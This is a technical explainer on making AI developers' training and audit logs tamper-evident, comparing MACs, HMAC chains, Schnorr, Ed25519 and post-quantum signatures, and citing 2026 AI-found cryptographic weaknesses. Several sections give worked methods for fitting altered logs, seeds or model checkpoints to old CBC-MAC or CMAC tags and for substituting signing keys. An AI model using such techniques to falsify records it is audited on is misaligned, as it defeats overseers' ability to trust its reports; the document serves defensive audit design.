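Premise 1 is part of how CBC-MAC and CMAC work. Premise 2 is hard to give up because the auditor needs the key to check anything. But the auditor could use the same key to create a tag, so the tag can't prove to the court which party made it.

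If a court accepts a log because a respected auditor has no reason to forge it, the court is trusting the auditor's word, which it could have done without a tag. If the auditor points to an email in which the developer sent the tag, the court is relying on the mail server's records. The tag itself doesn't show which party computed it, so a guilty developer can offer the same defense as an honest one whose auditor forged the log.

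The court also can't check the tag, because it doesn't have the key. Giving the key to the court or the regulator would let them run the calculation, but step 3 would still hold. A digital signature avoids the problem, since the auditor can check one without being able to make one.

### Fitting a different log to an old tag

Sharing the key also causes a worse and less familiar problem with CBC-MAC, which matters even if no dispute reaches a court. If a log produced in October matches a digest the auditor has held since March, the auditor knows it is the same log, because nobody can find two logs with the same digest. A matching CBC-MAC tag doesn't show this, because anyone with the key can find another log with the same tag almost instantly.

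Say the developer wants a new log to match the old tag t:

1. It writes the new log and leaves the last block, b, open.
2. It runs the chain forward through all the other blocks and gets a value c.
3. It sets b = D_K(t) XOR c.

The last step of the chain is then E_K(c XOR b) = E_K(D_K(t)) = t.

In the toy example, the decryption function is D(y) = 43(y − 13) mod 100, because 43 × 7 = 301, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. The developer wants the record to show a refusal rate of 88% instead of 45%, while keeping the old tag of 23.

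```
c1 = E(0 + 20)  = 153  ->  53
c2 = E(53 + 88) = E(41) = 300  ->  0
b  = D(23) - 0  = 430  ->  30
```

So the logs (20, 45, 31) and (20, 88, 30) both have the tag 23. The refusal rate is nearly twice as high in the second log, and the only other difference is that the seed is 30 instead of 31.

The open block can also come earlier, because the developer can run the chain backward from the tag through the later blocks and solve for it. If the format puts the seed before the refusal rate, (20, 94, 88) also has the tag 23.

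With AES, the developer cannot choose the value of the solved block, which comes out as 128 random-looking bits. These would look suspicious in a score field but normal in a seed field. Rerunning the training with the recorded seed might expose the change, but reruns are expensive and large runs seldom repeat exactly. If an auditor required seeds to follow a public formula, the developer could instead use a salt, a session identifier or any other field that is supposed to be random.

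Text logs take slightly more work, because 128 random bits rarely form only printable characters. If the log contains a random identifier that fills two blocks and is written in base64, a common encoding that uses 64 characters, the developer can try different values for one block and solve for the other. Each attempt has a (64/256)^16, or 2^-32, chance of giving only valid characters, so the developer needs about four billion attempts, which a laptop can make in minutes. Checkpoints need no search, because they are binary files, and training software often saves the state of its random number generator in them. A developer could replace the whole model tagged in March with a better-behaved one and adjust 16 bytes of that saved state so that the tag still matches.

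Bhaumik and colleagues showed that, given any tag, an attacker can pick any key and any log and solve for a last block that makes the log match the tag. A published CBC-MAC tag is therefore not a commitment to a log. A developer could publish 16 random bytes as a tag in March, before any log exists, and choose both the key and the log in October.

This is consistent with the proof by Bellare and colleagues, which covers only attackers without the key. The auditor also has the key, so it can make up a log that matches a genuine tag from the developer. The developer can therefore admit in court that it sent the tag and still deny that it sent the log.

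### CMAC and HMAC against someone with the key

The masks in CMAC don't fix this defect, because anyone with the key can calculate them. In the toy example, the two logs that share the CBC-MAC tag 23 also share the CMAC tag 5, since both last blocks get the same mask. Bhaumik and colleagues broke CMAC by running its last cipher call backward, just as with CBC-MAC.

Bhaumik and colleagues also designed a repair, CMAC-C1. If x is the input to the last cipher call, the new tag is E_K(x) XOR x. Nobody can work backward from such a tag to x, so a developer can no longer publish random bytes and fit a key and a log to them later. But a developer that tagged a real log in March knows x. It can keep the same key and write a new log with the same tag by setting a full last block to x XOR c XOR K1, where c is the cipher output for the block before it and K1 is the mask that CMAC-C1 keeps from CMAC.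 Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge this attack and leave a full repair of CMAC to future work.

HMAC, which uses a hash function instead of a block cipher, does much better:

```
HMAC(K, M) = H( (K XOR opad) ‖ H( (K XOR ipad) ‖ M ) )
```

Here opad and ipad are public constants, and HMAC first pads K with zeros to the length of H's input block, which is 512 bits for SHA-256. Suppose someone who knows K finds two logs with the same HMAC tag. If the logs' inner digests are equal, the inner hash has a collision. If they differ, the outer hash gives the same output for two different inputs, which is also a collision in H. So with a fixed key, finding two logs with the same tag is at least as hard as finding a collision in H, even for the developer. If H is MD5, the developer could do it, because it can compute collisions that take the key into account.

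The key should have a fixed length, such as 256 bits. If lengths can vary, adding a 0 to the end of a short key doesn't change the tag, because HMAC pads short keys with zeros. With fixed-length keys, Bhaumik and colleagues show that even an attacker who chooses both the keys and the logs has a chance of at most about 2σ²/2^n of making two tags match, where σ is the number of hash computations and n is the length of the digest. Their proof treats the hash function as ideal.

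| Method | Can someone without the key forge a tag? | Can a key-holder fit a new log to an old tag? | Can anyone fit a key and a log to random bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC-MAC | yes, if lengths vary | yes | yes |
| CMAC | no | yes | yes |
| CMAC-C1 | no | yes | no |
| HMAC-SHA-256, fixed key length | no | no | no |

An auditor who has held an HMAC tag since March can therefore treat it as a digest. HMAC can also serve as a commitment that hides a score. The developer generates a new random key for the record, publishes the tag, and later reveals the key and the record. The key serves as the salt.

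HMAC still doesn't show which key-holder wrote the record. The five-step argument applies to it unchanged.

### AI audit logs built on HMAC

Several tools that record AI agents' actions link log entries with HMAC. Each entry's tag covers the entry and the previous tag, so the log works like a hash chain with a key. HMAC is the right choice among shared-key methods, but the company that runs the agent usually creates and keeps the key.

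bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, a guide for operators of one such tool, is frank about the threat it has in mind, which is an attacker who can write to the log but can't read the key. The software therefore stores the key away from the log and refuses to start if other users of the machine can read it. The guide also tells operators not to recompute the tags to "fix" a broken chain, because that would destroy the evidence. That is sensible advice, and it shows that an operator is able to do it.

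Published results also assume that the attacker lacks the key. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), simulated attackers without the key tried five kinds of tampering 100 times each on ten-entry logs, and the check caught all 500 attempts. Someone with the key could have edited an entry, recomputed every later tag and escaped detection each time. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that a similar chain reveals tampering, under the explicit assumption that the adversary lacks the key. Its design also usefully adds a checkpoint that records the log's length, so an intruder can't cut off the latest entries unnoticed.

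Shared-key codes are sometimes marketed more boldly. Shotwell, in *We Published a Formal Spec for Tamper-Evident AI Audit Chains*, offers an HMAC chain to companies whose current logs contain "nothing a regulator would accept". Shotwell explains that only key-holders can produce or verify the chain, which means that a regulator without the key can do neither. When a reader asked about completeness, Shotwell agreed that the chain would still verify if the software failed to record an event.

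The checking code in Shotwell's post also skips any record that has no stored tag. An intruder without the key could therefore change record 5 and delete the tags from record 5 onward, and the code would still report an intact chain.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a log for AI agents in banks and hospitals as "third-party-attestable", but says that only the operator can verify it in the first version. The paper lists a compromised operator who alters old records among the threats, yet assumes that a trusted operator holds the HMAC key. The two are consistent only if the person altering the records is an employee who has no access to the key.

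An outsider needs the key to check a log of this kind. Even with the key, confirming that the entries and tags fit together means little, as with a hash chain, unless the outsider copied the latest tag at some earlier date. If the tool uses keys of fixed length, that tag fixes everything before it in the log.

An ordinary hash chain does this more simply, since anyone can recompute it without a key. The SHA-256 chain in Kodathala's gateway has a function that returns the current head so that operators can store it somewhere outside their control. IETF's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft log format for AI agents, also uses a plain SHA-256 chain and gives the operator the option of signing the records. A developer that expects trouble from an audit would probably leave the signatures out.

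## What a digital signature adds, and how long it lasts

An auditor who shares a key with the developer can't use the tags to prove to a court that the developer produced a record, because the auditor could have computed every tag alone. With a digital signature, the auditor checks the record with a public key that can't be used to sign, and a court can repeat the check. This works only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, and several announcements in 2026 made that less certain.

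### One key to sign and another to check

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. Key generation takes random bits and returns a private key and a matching public key.
2. Signing takes the private key and a record and returns a signature.
3. Verification takes the public key, a record and a signature, and returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it isn't.

Every signature that the signing algorithm makes must pass verification under the matching public key.

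Cryptographers define unforgeability for signatures with the same game they use for MACs, except that the attacker also has the public key and can test guesses on their own computer. Limiting failed attempts, which lets a MAC use a short tag, therefore doesn't protect a signature from guessing.

The game also assumes that the key's owner generated it honestly. In an audit, the developer generates its own keys, and some of the tricks below depend on that.

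### A Schnorr signature by hand

Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest schemes in 1989. It relies on the fact that raising a number to a power is easy, but working out which power someone used is hard if the numbers are large. This toy version uses powers of 2 mod 47, which repeat every 23 steps, so exponents are taken mod 23.

```
private key   x = 9
public key    X = 2^9 mod 47 = 42
```

To sign a record M in which item 217 scores 0, the developer does this:

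1. It picks a fresh secret number, k = 6, and computes R = 2^6 mod 47 = 17.
2. It computes a challenge e = H(R ‖ X ‖ M) mod 23. Suppose that e = 4.
3. It computes s = k + e·x mod 23, which is 6 + 36 = 42, or 19 mod 23.

The signature is the pair (17, 19). The auditor recomputes e from R, X and the record, and then tests this equation:

```
2^s  =  R · X^e       (mod 47)

2^19       =  3
17 · 42^4  =  17 · 14  =  238  ->  3
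```

The two sides agree because s = k + e·x, so 2^s is 2^k times (2^x)^e. The auditor never sees k or x. If someone changes the score to 1, the hash gives a different challenge, say 10. The right side becomes 17 · 42^10, which is 16 mod 47, and the check fails.

A forger who doesn't know x could pick s and e first and solve the equation for R, but the forgery fails unless hashing that R happens to give the chosen e. The toy scheme has only 23 possible challenges, so a forger would probably succeed by luck within a few dozen attempts.

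Ed25519, a widely used modern scheme, has about 2^252 possible challenges. It uses Schnorr's equation with points on an elliptic curve, which software adds instead of multiplying:

```
S · B  =  R + e · A
```

Here B is a fixed public point, A is the public key, and e comes from the hash function SHA-512. R and S take 32 bytes each. The best published attack on the private key takes about 2^126 steps.

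### How a signature inherits the weaknesses of its hash

Many older schemes hash the record first and sign only the digest. If two records have the same digest, a signature on one is valid for the other. The twelve election PDFs share one MD5 digest, so a signature on that digest would be valid for all twelve.

Schnorr's scheme puts R in front of the record before hashing. An outsider can't predict R, so they can't prepare in advance a harmless file for the developer to sign and a harmful one to replace it. The developer chooses R, so it can fix R first and then look for two logs that give the same challenge. With Ed25519 this takes about 2^126 hashes, by the usual birthday calculation, unless someone discovers a faster way to find SHA-512 collisions.

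Developers rarely sign a large file directly. Ed25519 has to read the record twice to sign it, which is slow for a two-terabyte checkpoint, so they usually sign a digest or the Merkle root of a whole log instead. The signature is then valid for any log with that root, so a strong signature scheme can't make up for a weak hash function in the tree.

### Evidence that the auditor can pass on

A shared-key tag is worthless in court because the auditor has the key and could have made the tag. With a signature, the auditor has only the public key, so the auditor could not have made the signature. To check it, the court needs the record, the signature and the public key, none of which would help a forger. A signature is transferable evidence because the developer's own expert, or a different regulator ten years later, can run the same check.

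The audit rules should state which version of the Ed25519 verification equation everyone must use, because the standard allows two. The second version multiplies both sides of the first by 8. A dishonest signer can construct a signature that passes the second version but fails the first, so an auditor could accept a log that a court's software rejects.

Transferability has a cost for the developer. If someone leaks a signed transcript, the signature proves to every reader that it is genuine.

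### Non-repudiation, premise by premise

Vendors often promise "non-repudiation", which means that a signer can't later deny having signed. The argument for it goes like this:

1. The signature on this log passes verification under the public key A.
2. Only someone with the private key for A could have made it.
3. A is the developer's public key.
4. Nobody except the developer had the private key at the time.
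5. So the developer signed this log.

Anyone can check premise 1. Premise 2 follows from unforgeability, but only if the key is proper. If the developer registers the curve's zero point as its public key, e · A is zero whatever the record contains, and the equation reduces to S · B = R. Anyone can then make a pair that satisfies it, and that pair is a valid signature for every log. Some verification software accepts this key, so the auditor should test for it and a few related weak keys at registration.

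Premise 3 is not mathematical, because a public key is a number with no name attached. On the web, a certificate authority signs a statement that a key belongs to a particular site, and a higher authority vouches for that authority's key. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains how the damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in this chain. A thief who steals a site's key can impersonate that site, while a thief who steals an intermediate authority's key can issue certificates for any site.

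Each authority in the chain is another party that a developer can blame if it wants to disown a log. Few companies train the largest models, so a regulator can do without the chain. An officer of the developer can hand over the public key in person, sign a paper form that contains it, and prove possession of the private key by signing a random challenge on the spot.

The developer's lawyers will probably attack premise 4. Someone who steals the developer's key can do the same calculation with it, so the thief's signatures look the same as the developer's. The thief can also write any date into a log. If the developer reports in October that someone stole its key, a damaging log dated March might be the thief's work, and so might every other log signed with that key.

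A developer could even arrange the theft itself. If it signs two records with the same k, anyone can subtract one equation from the other and calculate the private key:

```
x = (s - s') / (e - e')
```

Ed25519 software normally derives k from the record and a secret, which prevents accidents. But the auditor can't see how the developer chose k, so they can't tell a staged mistake from a real one.

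Security hardware makes a private key more expensive to steal. A TPM, a chip found in most business computers, keeps the key inside and signs on request. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from one costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, which would not stop a rival or a foreign intelligence service. An intruder who controls the computer can also have the chip sign without needing to extract the key.

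Having an independent party timestamp each signature on arrival helps more, because someone who stole the signing key in October couldn't have made a signature timestamped in March. The audit rules can also hold the developer to every signature made before it reports a theft, much as the law already attaches presumptions to some electronic seals.

Even when all four premises hold, the developer can sign one log in which item 217 scores 0 and another in which it scores 1, and both signatures will be valid. Unlike a tag, however, a signature lets anyone who obtains both logs prove the contradiction to a court. For this to work, each log has to identify the run and include its own position in the sequence. Otherwise, the developer can call the second log a correction.

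The developer can also sign a log it made up. The signature proves who made the false statement, which is useful if lying to the regulator carries a penalty.

### Finding a second key for an old signature

In a key-substitution attack, someone takes an existing signature and finds a different public key under which it is also valid. The toy scheme resists this because it includes the public key in the hash. Suppose a variant leaves the key out, so that e = H(R ‖ M). In March the developer signs the log with a score of 0, for which e is 4, and again gets the signature (17, 19). The developer wants the same signature to be valid for a log with a score of 1, for which e is 10.

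Under the public key 42 the second log fails. But the developer knows k, so it can solve s = k + e·x for a new private key:

```
x' = (19 - 6) / 10 mod 23 = 22       (because 10 · 22 = 220 = 9 · 23 + 13)
X' = 2^22 mod 47 = 24

2^19        =  3
17 · 24^10  =  17 · 14  =  238  ->  3
```

The signature (17, 19) is now valid for the first log under key 42 and for the second log under key 24. If the developer registers 24 as a subsidiary's key, an auditor who kept only the signature can't tell which log it belonged to.

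An outsider can calculate the public key 24 as well, but not the private key 22, because calculating that requires k. A registrar who makes each applicant sign a random challenge will therefore stop outsiders but not the developer.

ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme common in website certificates, has a related weakness. Anyone who has an ECDSA signature and the record it signs can almost always calculate a second public key that also verifies that signature on that record. A signer who registers the two keys under different company names can make one signature appear to come from either company.

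Hashing the public key together with the record stops these attacks, because the developer would need to know the new key before computing the challenge that determines it. Ed25519 does this, as do the newer schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, described below. With ECDSA, the developer should include its public key in the record, and the auditor should reject any record that names a different key from the one used to check its signature.

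### Signatures that have to last ten years

A court might need a 2026 training log in 2036, for example if a model causes harm after years of use. If someone has learned by then to calculate private keys from public ones, a forger could sign a fake log and date it 2026. A developer could also disown its genuine logs just by pointing out that this attack exists, since anyone could have forged them.

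After a signature scheme is broken, an old signature can still be trusted if it has an independent timestamp from before the break that has been renewed from time to time. It is better, though, to start with a signature that is likely to last.

Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to cause such a break. A large enough one could defeat Ed25519, ECDSA and the older scheme RSA by running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but none that large exists. NIST, the US standards agency, already has standards for replacements, including ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order this year moved the US government's switching deadline from 2035 to 2030.

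Then AI models began to find weaknesses. The announcements are easy to confuse, and they have very different consequences for a signed record.

### July: the attack on HAWK

HAWK was a proposed lattice signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Its signatures were short, at 555 bytes for the smaller version meant for real use. It had passed two rounds of expert review, and in May NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the candidates that advanced.

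On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK found by Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but did not know whether an attacker could find one. The model found one, although one of its agents had dismissed the idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising it was not a lattice expert.

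The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK-256 is a deliberately small version of HAWK that the designers published as a challenge. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported a running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys were about half as strong as the designers had believed.

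The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They explained on the scheme's website, *Hawk*, that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. All the important details of the attack are public, including demonstration code. The attack does not carry over to ML-DSA.

The cryptographer Matthew Green described the attack in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) as a more thorough application of existing tools. That should worry anyone choosing a scheme for records kept for ten years, because it means two years of expert review can miss an attack that uses familiar techniques.

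### November: the lattice papers

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The attack concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Only ML-DSA matters for records, because it produces signatures, while ML-KEM sets up encryption keys.

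The new attack is more efficient than older ones only when the structured pieces of the lattice are extremely large. If n is the size of a piece and the number of pieces stays fixed, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n), far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But ML-DSA always uses pieces of size 256, and its stronger versions use more pieces, which greatly increases the computation the attack needs.

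A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), saw the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. An ordinary attack of 2^128 operations is already out of reach. Anthropic found no improved attack for conventional computers.

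Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations that use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys carries more risk than this attack. That is sound advice for a web server, which can switch schemes next year, but it is less reassuring for a log signed today whose signature a court must be able to trust in 2036. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever extend to the real parameters. Otto quoted Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards" over the long run.

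### December: weaknesses that nobody has described

On December 2 the NSA (2026) urged operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. The companies said the discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers.

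The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, which means that better software won't fix them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. Nobody has yet made public which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or when the companies found the weaknesses.

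Outsiders have tried to infer the algorithms from the NSA's wording. The advisory tells operators to look in particular for algorithms including EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) and all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. It accepts P-384 and RSA as interim choices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Ed25519's, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list would have appeared without any new attack.

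Garrett also pointed to evidence from outside the advisory. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, a 256-bit curve, but will go on trusting those that use 2048-bit RSA, which standard estimates rate as weaker. Google is forcing certificate authorities to replace keys in a hurry, which is costly, so this is better evidence than the wording of a list. It is still indirect, because Chrome will continue to accept P-256 for individual sites and Ed25519 uses a different curve.

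Not everyone thinks RSA is safe either. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. In a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

An auditor should not rely on an Ed25519 signature alone for long-lived records, whether or not the doubts about the scheme turn out to be correct. A developer that signs only with Ed25519 today may be able to say in 2036 that experts already doubted the scheme at the time of signing.

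AI audits face a further problem of their own, because the two companies that know the weaknesses also train models, and outsiders want to check their records. A company doesn't need a mathematical break to misuse its own key, but a break could let it forge the signature of an auditor, an outside laboratory or a timestamping service. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings, and nothing suggests that either would misuse them. But an outside check shouldn't have to depend on the companies' restraint, so auditors and timestamping services need post-quantum signatures as much as developers do.

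### Signatures built from hash functions

Leslie Lamport published the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. It works like this:

1. The developer draws 256 pairs of random 32-byte strings and keeps them secret.
2. It hashes all 512 strings and publishes the results as its public key.
3. To sign a record, it computes the record's 256-bit digest and reveals one string from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
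4. The auditor hashes the revealed strings and compares the results with the public key.

To sign a record with a different digest, a forger needs at least one string that the developer did not reveal, which means finding a preimage of a published hash. The key can safely sign only one record, because a second signature would reveal more of the strings. SLH-DSA uses shorter one-time keys and arranges a very large number of them in Merkle trees, so a single 32-byte public key covers them all.

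Hash-based signatures should last because they need no algebraic structure. Green points out that most public-key schemes depend on a mathematical problem with a shortcut for the key-holder, and that people have found only a handful of such problems. Cipher designers can instead combine messy operations until nobody can untangle them. Hash functions are designed in much the same way, so Shor's algorithm doesn't work against them because it needs structure to exploit.

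SLH-DSA also adds hardly any new assumption to an audit, because its security depends on a hash function and the auditor already relies on one for every digest and Merkle root. If that function failed badly, the auditor could no longer trust the digests and roots, whichever signature scheme was used.

The price is size:

| Scheme | Signature | Public key | Relies on | Work for a dishonest signer to make one signature fit two records |
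|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | elliptic curves and a hash function | about 2^126 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes | lattices and a hash function | about 2^192 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | a hash function | about 2^115 |

The last column assumes a properly generated key and a signature on the record itself. If the developer signs a SHA-256 root instead, it can also search for a collision in the root, which takes about 2^128 hashes. SLH-DSA-128s has the lowest figure even though its designers protected it against collisions by mixing a random value into the hash of the record. This stops outsiders from preparing a collision in advance. But the developer chooses the value, so it can run a birthday search over the 231 bits that the scheme takes from the hash. That search is still infeasible, and it is harder against the larger versions of SLH-DSA.

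Signature size would matter if the developer signed every entry. Separate signatures on the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's widened search would fill about 31 gigabytes with Ed25519 and 3.8 terabytes with SLH-DSA-128s. Each SLH-DSA-128s signature also takes about two million hash computations, or on the order of a second. But a developer that uses SLH-DSA-128s to sign one Merkle root every evening for ten years makes only about 3,650 signatures, which fit into 29 megabytes.

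### Signing with two schemes

A developer can also sign the same root with two schemes, and the auditor can require both signatures to be valid, so a forger has to break both schemes. CIRG encourages combinations that rest on different mathematics, and the remote-login program OpenSSH already supports keys that pair ML-DSA with Ed25519.

For records that have to last, ML-DSA-65 with SLH-DSA-128s is a better pair than the OpenSSH one, because Ed25519 could be broken, leaving the OpenSSH pair to rely on its lattice signature alone. The two post-quantum signatures together take 11,165 bytes, or about 41 megabytes for ten years of signing once each evening. The hash-based SLH-DSA signature will still be valid evidence if someone improves the lattice attack until it works, and so will the ML-DSA signature if someone finds a flaw in SLH-DSA's construction that leaves the underlying hash function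 intact.

Verifiers must require both signatures, because if either one is enough, a forger needs to break only the weaker scheme. Hurst describes the same problem with certificates, where a browser that trusts a new authority key remains exposed for as long as it also trusts the old one. The signed record should therefore list both public keys and state that it needs two signatures, so that nobody can remove one and present the other as complete. The developer must publish an end date for each retired key, and any signature made with that key needs independent proof that it was made before that date.

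A second signature scheme doesn't help if both signatures cover the same weak digest, so a developer that computes a second root with SHA3-256 as a safety margin should sign both roots with each scheme. The private keys should be kept on separate devices controlled by different people, so that a thief who gets into one device doesn't get both keys.

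## Can a shared-key code be made to convince a third party?

A shared-key tag can't convince a court, because the auditor who presents it could have made it. Signatures avoid that problem, but the post-quantum ones are large, and the public doesn't know which of the smaller ones are still safe. HMAC has neither drawback, so it would be useful if a different arrangement of keys could let its tags convince a court.

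### The case for a shared key

An HMAC-SHA-256 tag is fast to compute, takes 32 bytes, and isn't vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, put symmetric cryptography, which includes HMAC, at three to five orders of magnitude more efficient than public-key cryptography in general. Simple electronics can run symmetric cryptography for years on a battery, and Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, add that an inspector who distrusts the manufacturer can more easily check such electronics for hidden features.

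Speed matters little for a training log, because the developer can sign one Merkle root every evening. It matters more for a small device that sends readings constantly, such as a power meter in a data centre.

A regulator may also need a court less than assumed earlier. If it can delay a release on its own authority, it only has to convince itself, and a tag is enough for that until the developer appeals.

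### Giving the key to someone other than the auditor

Suppose the developer shares its key with the regulator but not the auditor. The auditor forwards each log to the regulator, which checks the tag. A court can then rule out forgery by the auditor but not by the regulator, which is probably the party bringing the case. This arrangement convinces the regulator, but everyone else has to trust that the regulator didn't forge the log.

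An escrow agent with no stake in the outcome is a better key-holder. It can tell the auditor, the regulator and the court whether a tag is valid, as long as they all trust it not to forge logs or leak the key. The agent must also still exist and have the key if a dispute arises ten years later.

The agent can avoid giving both sides the same key. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, showed how in *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* (1987). In these codes, an arbiter gives the sender a rule for encoding messages and the receiver a different rule for checking them. The receiver's rule accepts more messages than the sender's rule can produce, and the receiver doesn't know which ones the sender can produce. A receiver who invents a message will therefore probably choose one that the sender could not have produced, and the arbiter, who knows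 both rules, will notice. The codes are secure even against someone with unlimited computing power, but the arbiter could still forge anything. Later designs that were supposed to work without a fully trusted arbiter turned out to need one.

Tamper-resistant hardware can replace the agent. The developer gets a box that only makes tags, the auditor gets a box that only checks them, and both boxes contain the same key, which neither party can read. A valid tag must then have come from the developer's box. The developer also can't create a new log that matches an old CMAC tag, because that requires knowing the key.

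Everyone now has to trust the manufacturer and whoever loaded the keys, and believe that nobody has extracted the key from either box. Garrett estimates that extraction is cheap enough that a developer could plausibly accuse the auditor of paying for it. With signatures, the auditor's equipment contains no key that could be stolen and used to forge a signature.

### Publishing the key after lodging the tag

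Perrig and colleagues designed TESLA for broadcasts to many receivers who don't trust one another. If all the receivers held the same key, each could forge messages to the others, and a developer that shared one key with five auditors would have the same problem. In TESLA only the sender has the key when the tag goes out, and everyone gets it later. For a daily log it would work like this:

1. The developer draws a random key K365 and computes K364 = F(K365), K363 = F(K364) and so on down to K0, where F is a function that nobody can reverse.
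2. It signs K0 and a timetable for publishing the other keys, and gives both to the auditors.
3. On day 100 it sends out the log with an HMAC tag made from K100.
4. On day 102 it publishes K100.
5. Each auditor checks that F(K100) equals K99, which they already have, and then checks the tag.

An auditor must reject any tag that arrives after the developer could have published its key, so the auditor needs to know roughly how far ahead the developer's clock might be. With a two-day delay before the key is published, ordinary clocks are accurate enough.

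From day 102 anyone can make a valid tag for day 100. An auditor remembers when the tag arrived, but a court would have to trust the auditor's account. Perrig and colleagues acknowledge that a receiver can know where a message came from but "cannot prove this to a third party".

An independent party can supply the proof by recording the tag before the key comes out. The court can then reason as follows:

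1. The independent party had this tag on day 100.
2. On day 100 only the developer knew K100.
3. Applying F to K100 a hundred times gives K0, which the developer signed.
4. The tag matches this log under K100.
5. So the developer made the tag, and made it for this log.

Step 5 needs HMAC with keys of fixed length. Once K100 is public, anyone could fit a different log to a CBC-MAC tag.

This version can convince anyone who trusts the independent party's dates and the signature on K0. The developer can still dispute step 2 by claiming that someone stole its keys. But it can't easily hide one bad day by withholding a single key. Anyone can compute K100 from K101 or any later key, so to withhold K100 the developer would have to stop publishing keys altogether.

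At first only one party has the key, and later everyone does, so it is no longer shared in the ordinary sense. In effect, the developer has built a signature scheme from a MAC and a clock that someone else runs. This scheme is attractive for a meter that sends a reading every second. For a log that the developer closes once a day, an SLH-DSA signature serves the same purpose without a timetable for publishing keys.

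### How Messenger checks a reported message

Facebook needed a way to check reports of abuse in encrypted chats that it could not read. A recipient might invent an abusive message and attribute it to someone else. The solution, known as message franking, uses two layers of HMAC, which Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes:

1. The sender draws a random value N, includes it in the message M, and computes T = HMAC(N, M). The sender encrypts M but leaves T readable.
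2. Facebook computes R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context), where K is Facebook's own key and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards everything to the recipient.
3. The recipient decrypts M and recomputes T. If T is wrong, the recipient's software discards the message.
4. To report M, the recipient sends Facebook M, N, R and the context, and Facebook recomputes both values.

An AI developer could send transcripts to its auditor through a neutral platform in the same way. The platform would not see the transcripts, but if the auditor later reported one, the platform could confirm that the developer had sent exactly that text. Without K, the auditor couldn't get an invented transcript confirmed. Everyone else would have to trust the platform, since it could forge R for any text.

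T must commit the sender to one message even though the sender chooses its key, which rules out CBC-MAC. Facebook's encryption method for attachments did not commit the sender to one content, and Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed that a malicious user could exploit this to send an offensive image that the recipient could see but not report. A developer could use the same flaw to show an auditor a transcript that the platform would then refuse to confirm.

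A report can also mislead by leaving messages out. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example in which Bob's reply looks like mockery of Alice's loss because Alice omits the message he was answering. The paper proposes that the platform keep four counters for each conversation, for the messages each person has sent and received. The platform includes the current counts in its tags, so a moderator can see the order of the reported messages and how many others the report leaves out. In an audit, the counters would protect the developer from an auditor who quoted only three of forty transcripts, but they would not count a transcript that the developer never sent.

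### Evidence meant for one reader

Facebook's white paper lists "third-party deniability" among its goals, meaning that nobody outside Facebook can check a report cryptographically. A developer might want the same protection for transcripts it gives a regulator. Anyone can verify a leaked transcript if it is signed, but if it has only a shared-key tag, the regulator's staff could have forged it, since they hold the key too. A developer that uses shared-key tags may therefore be willing to show the regulator more, and sooner.

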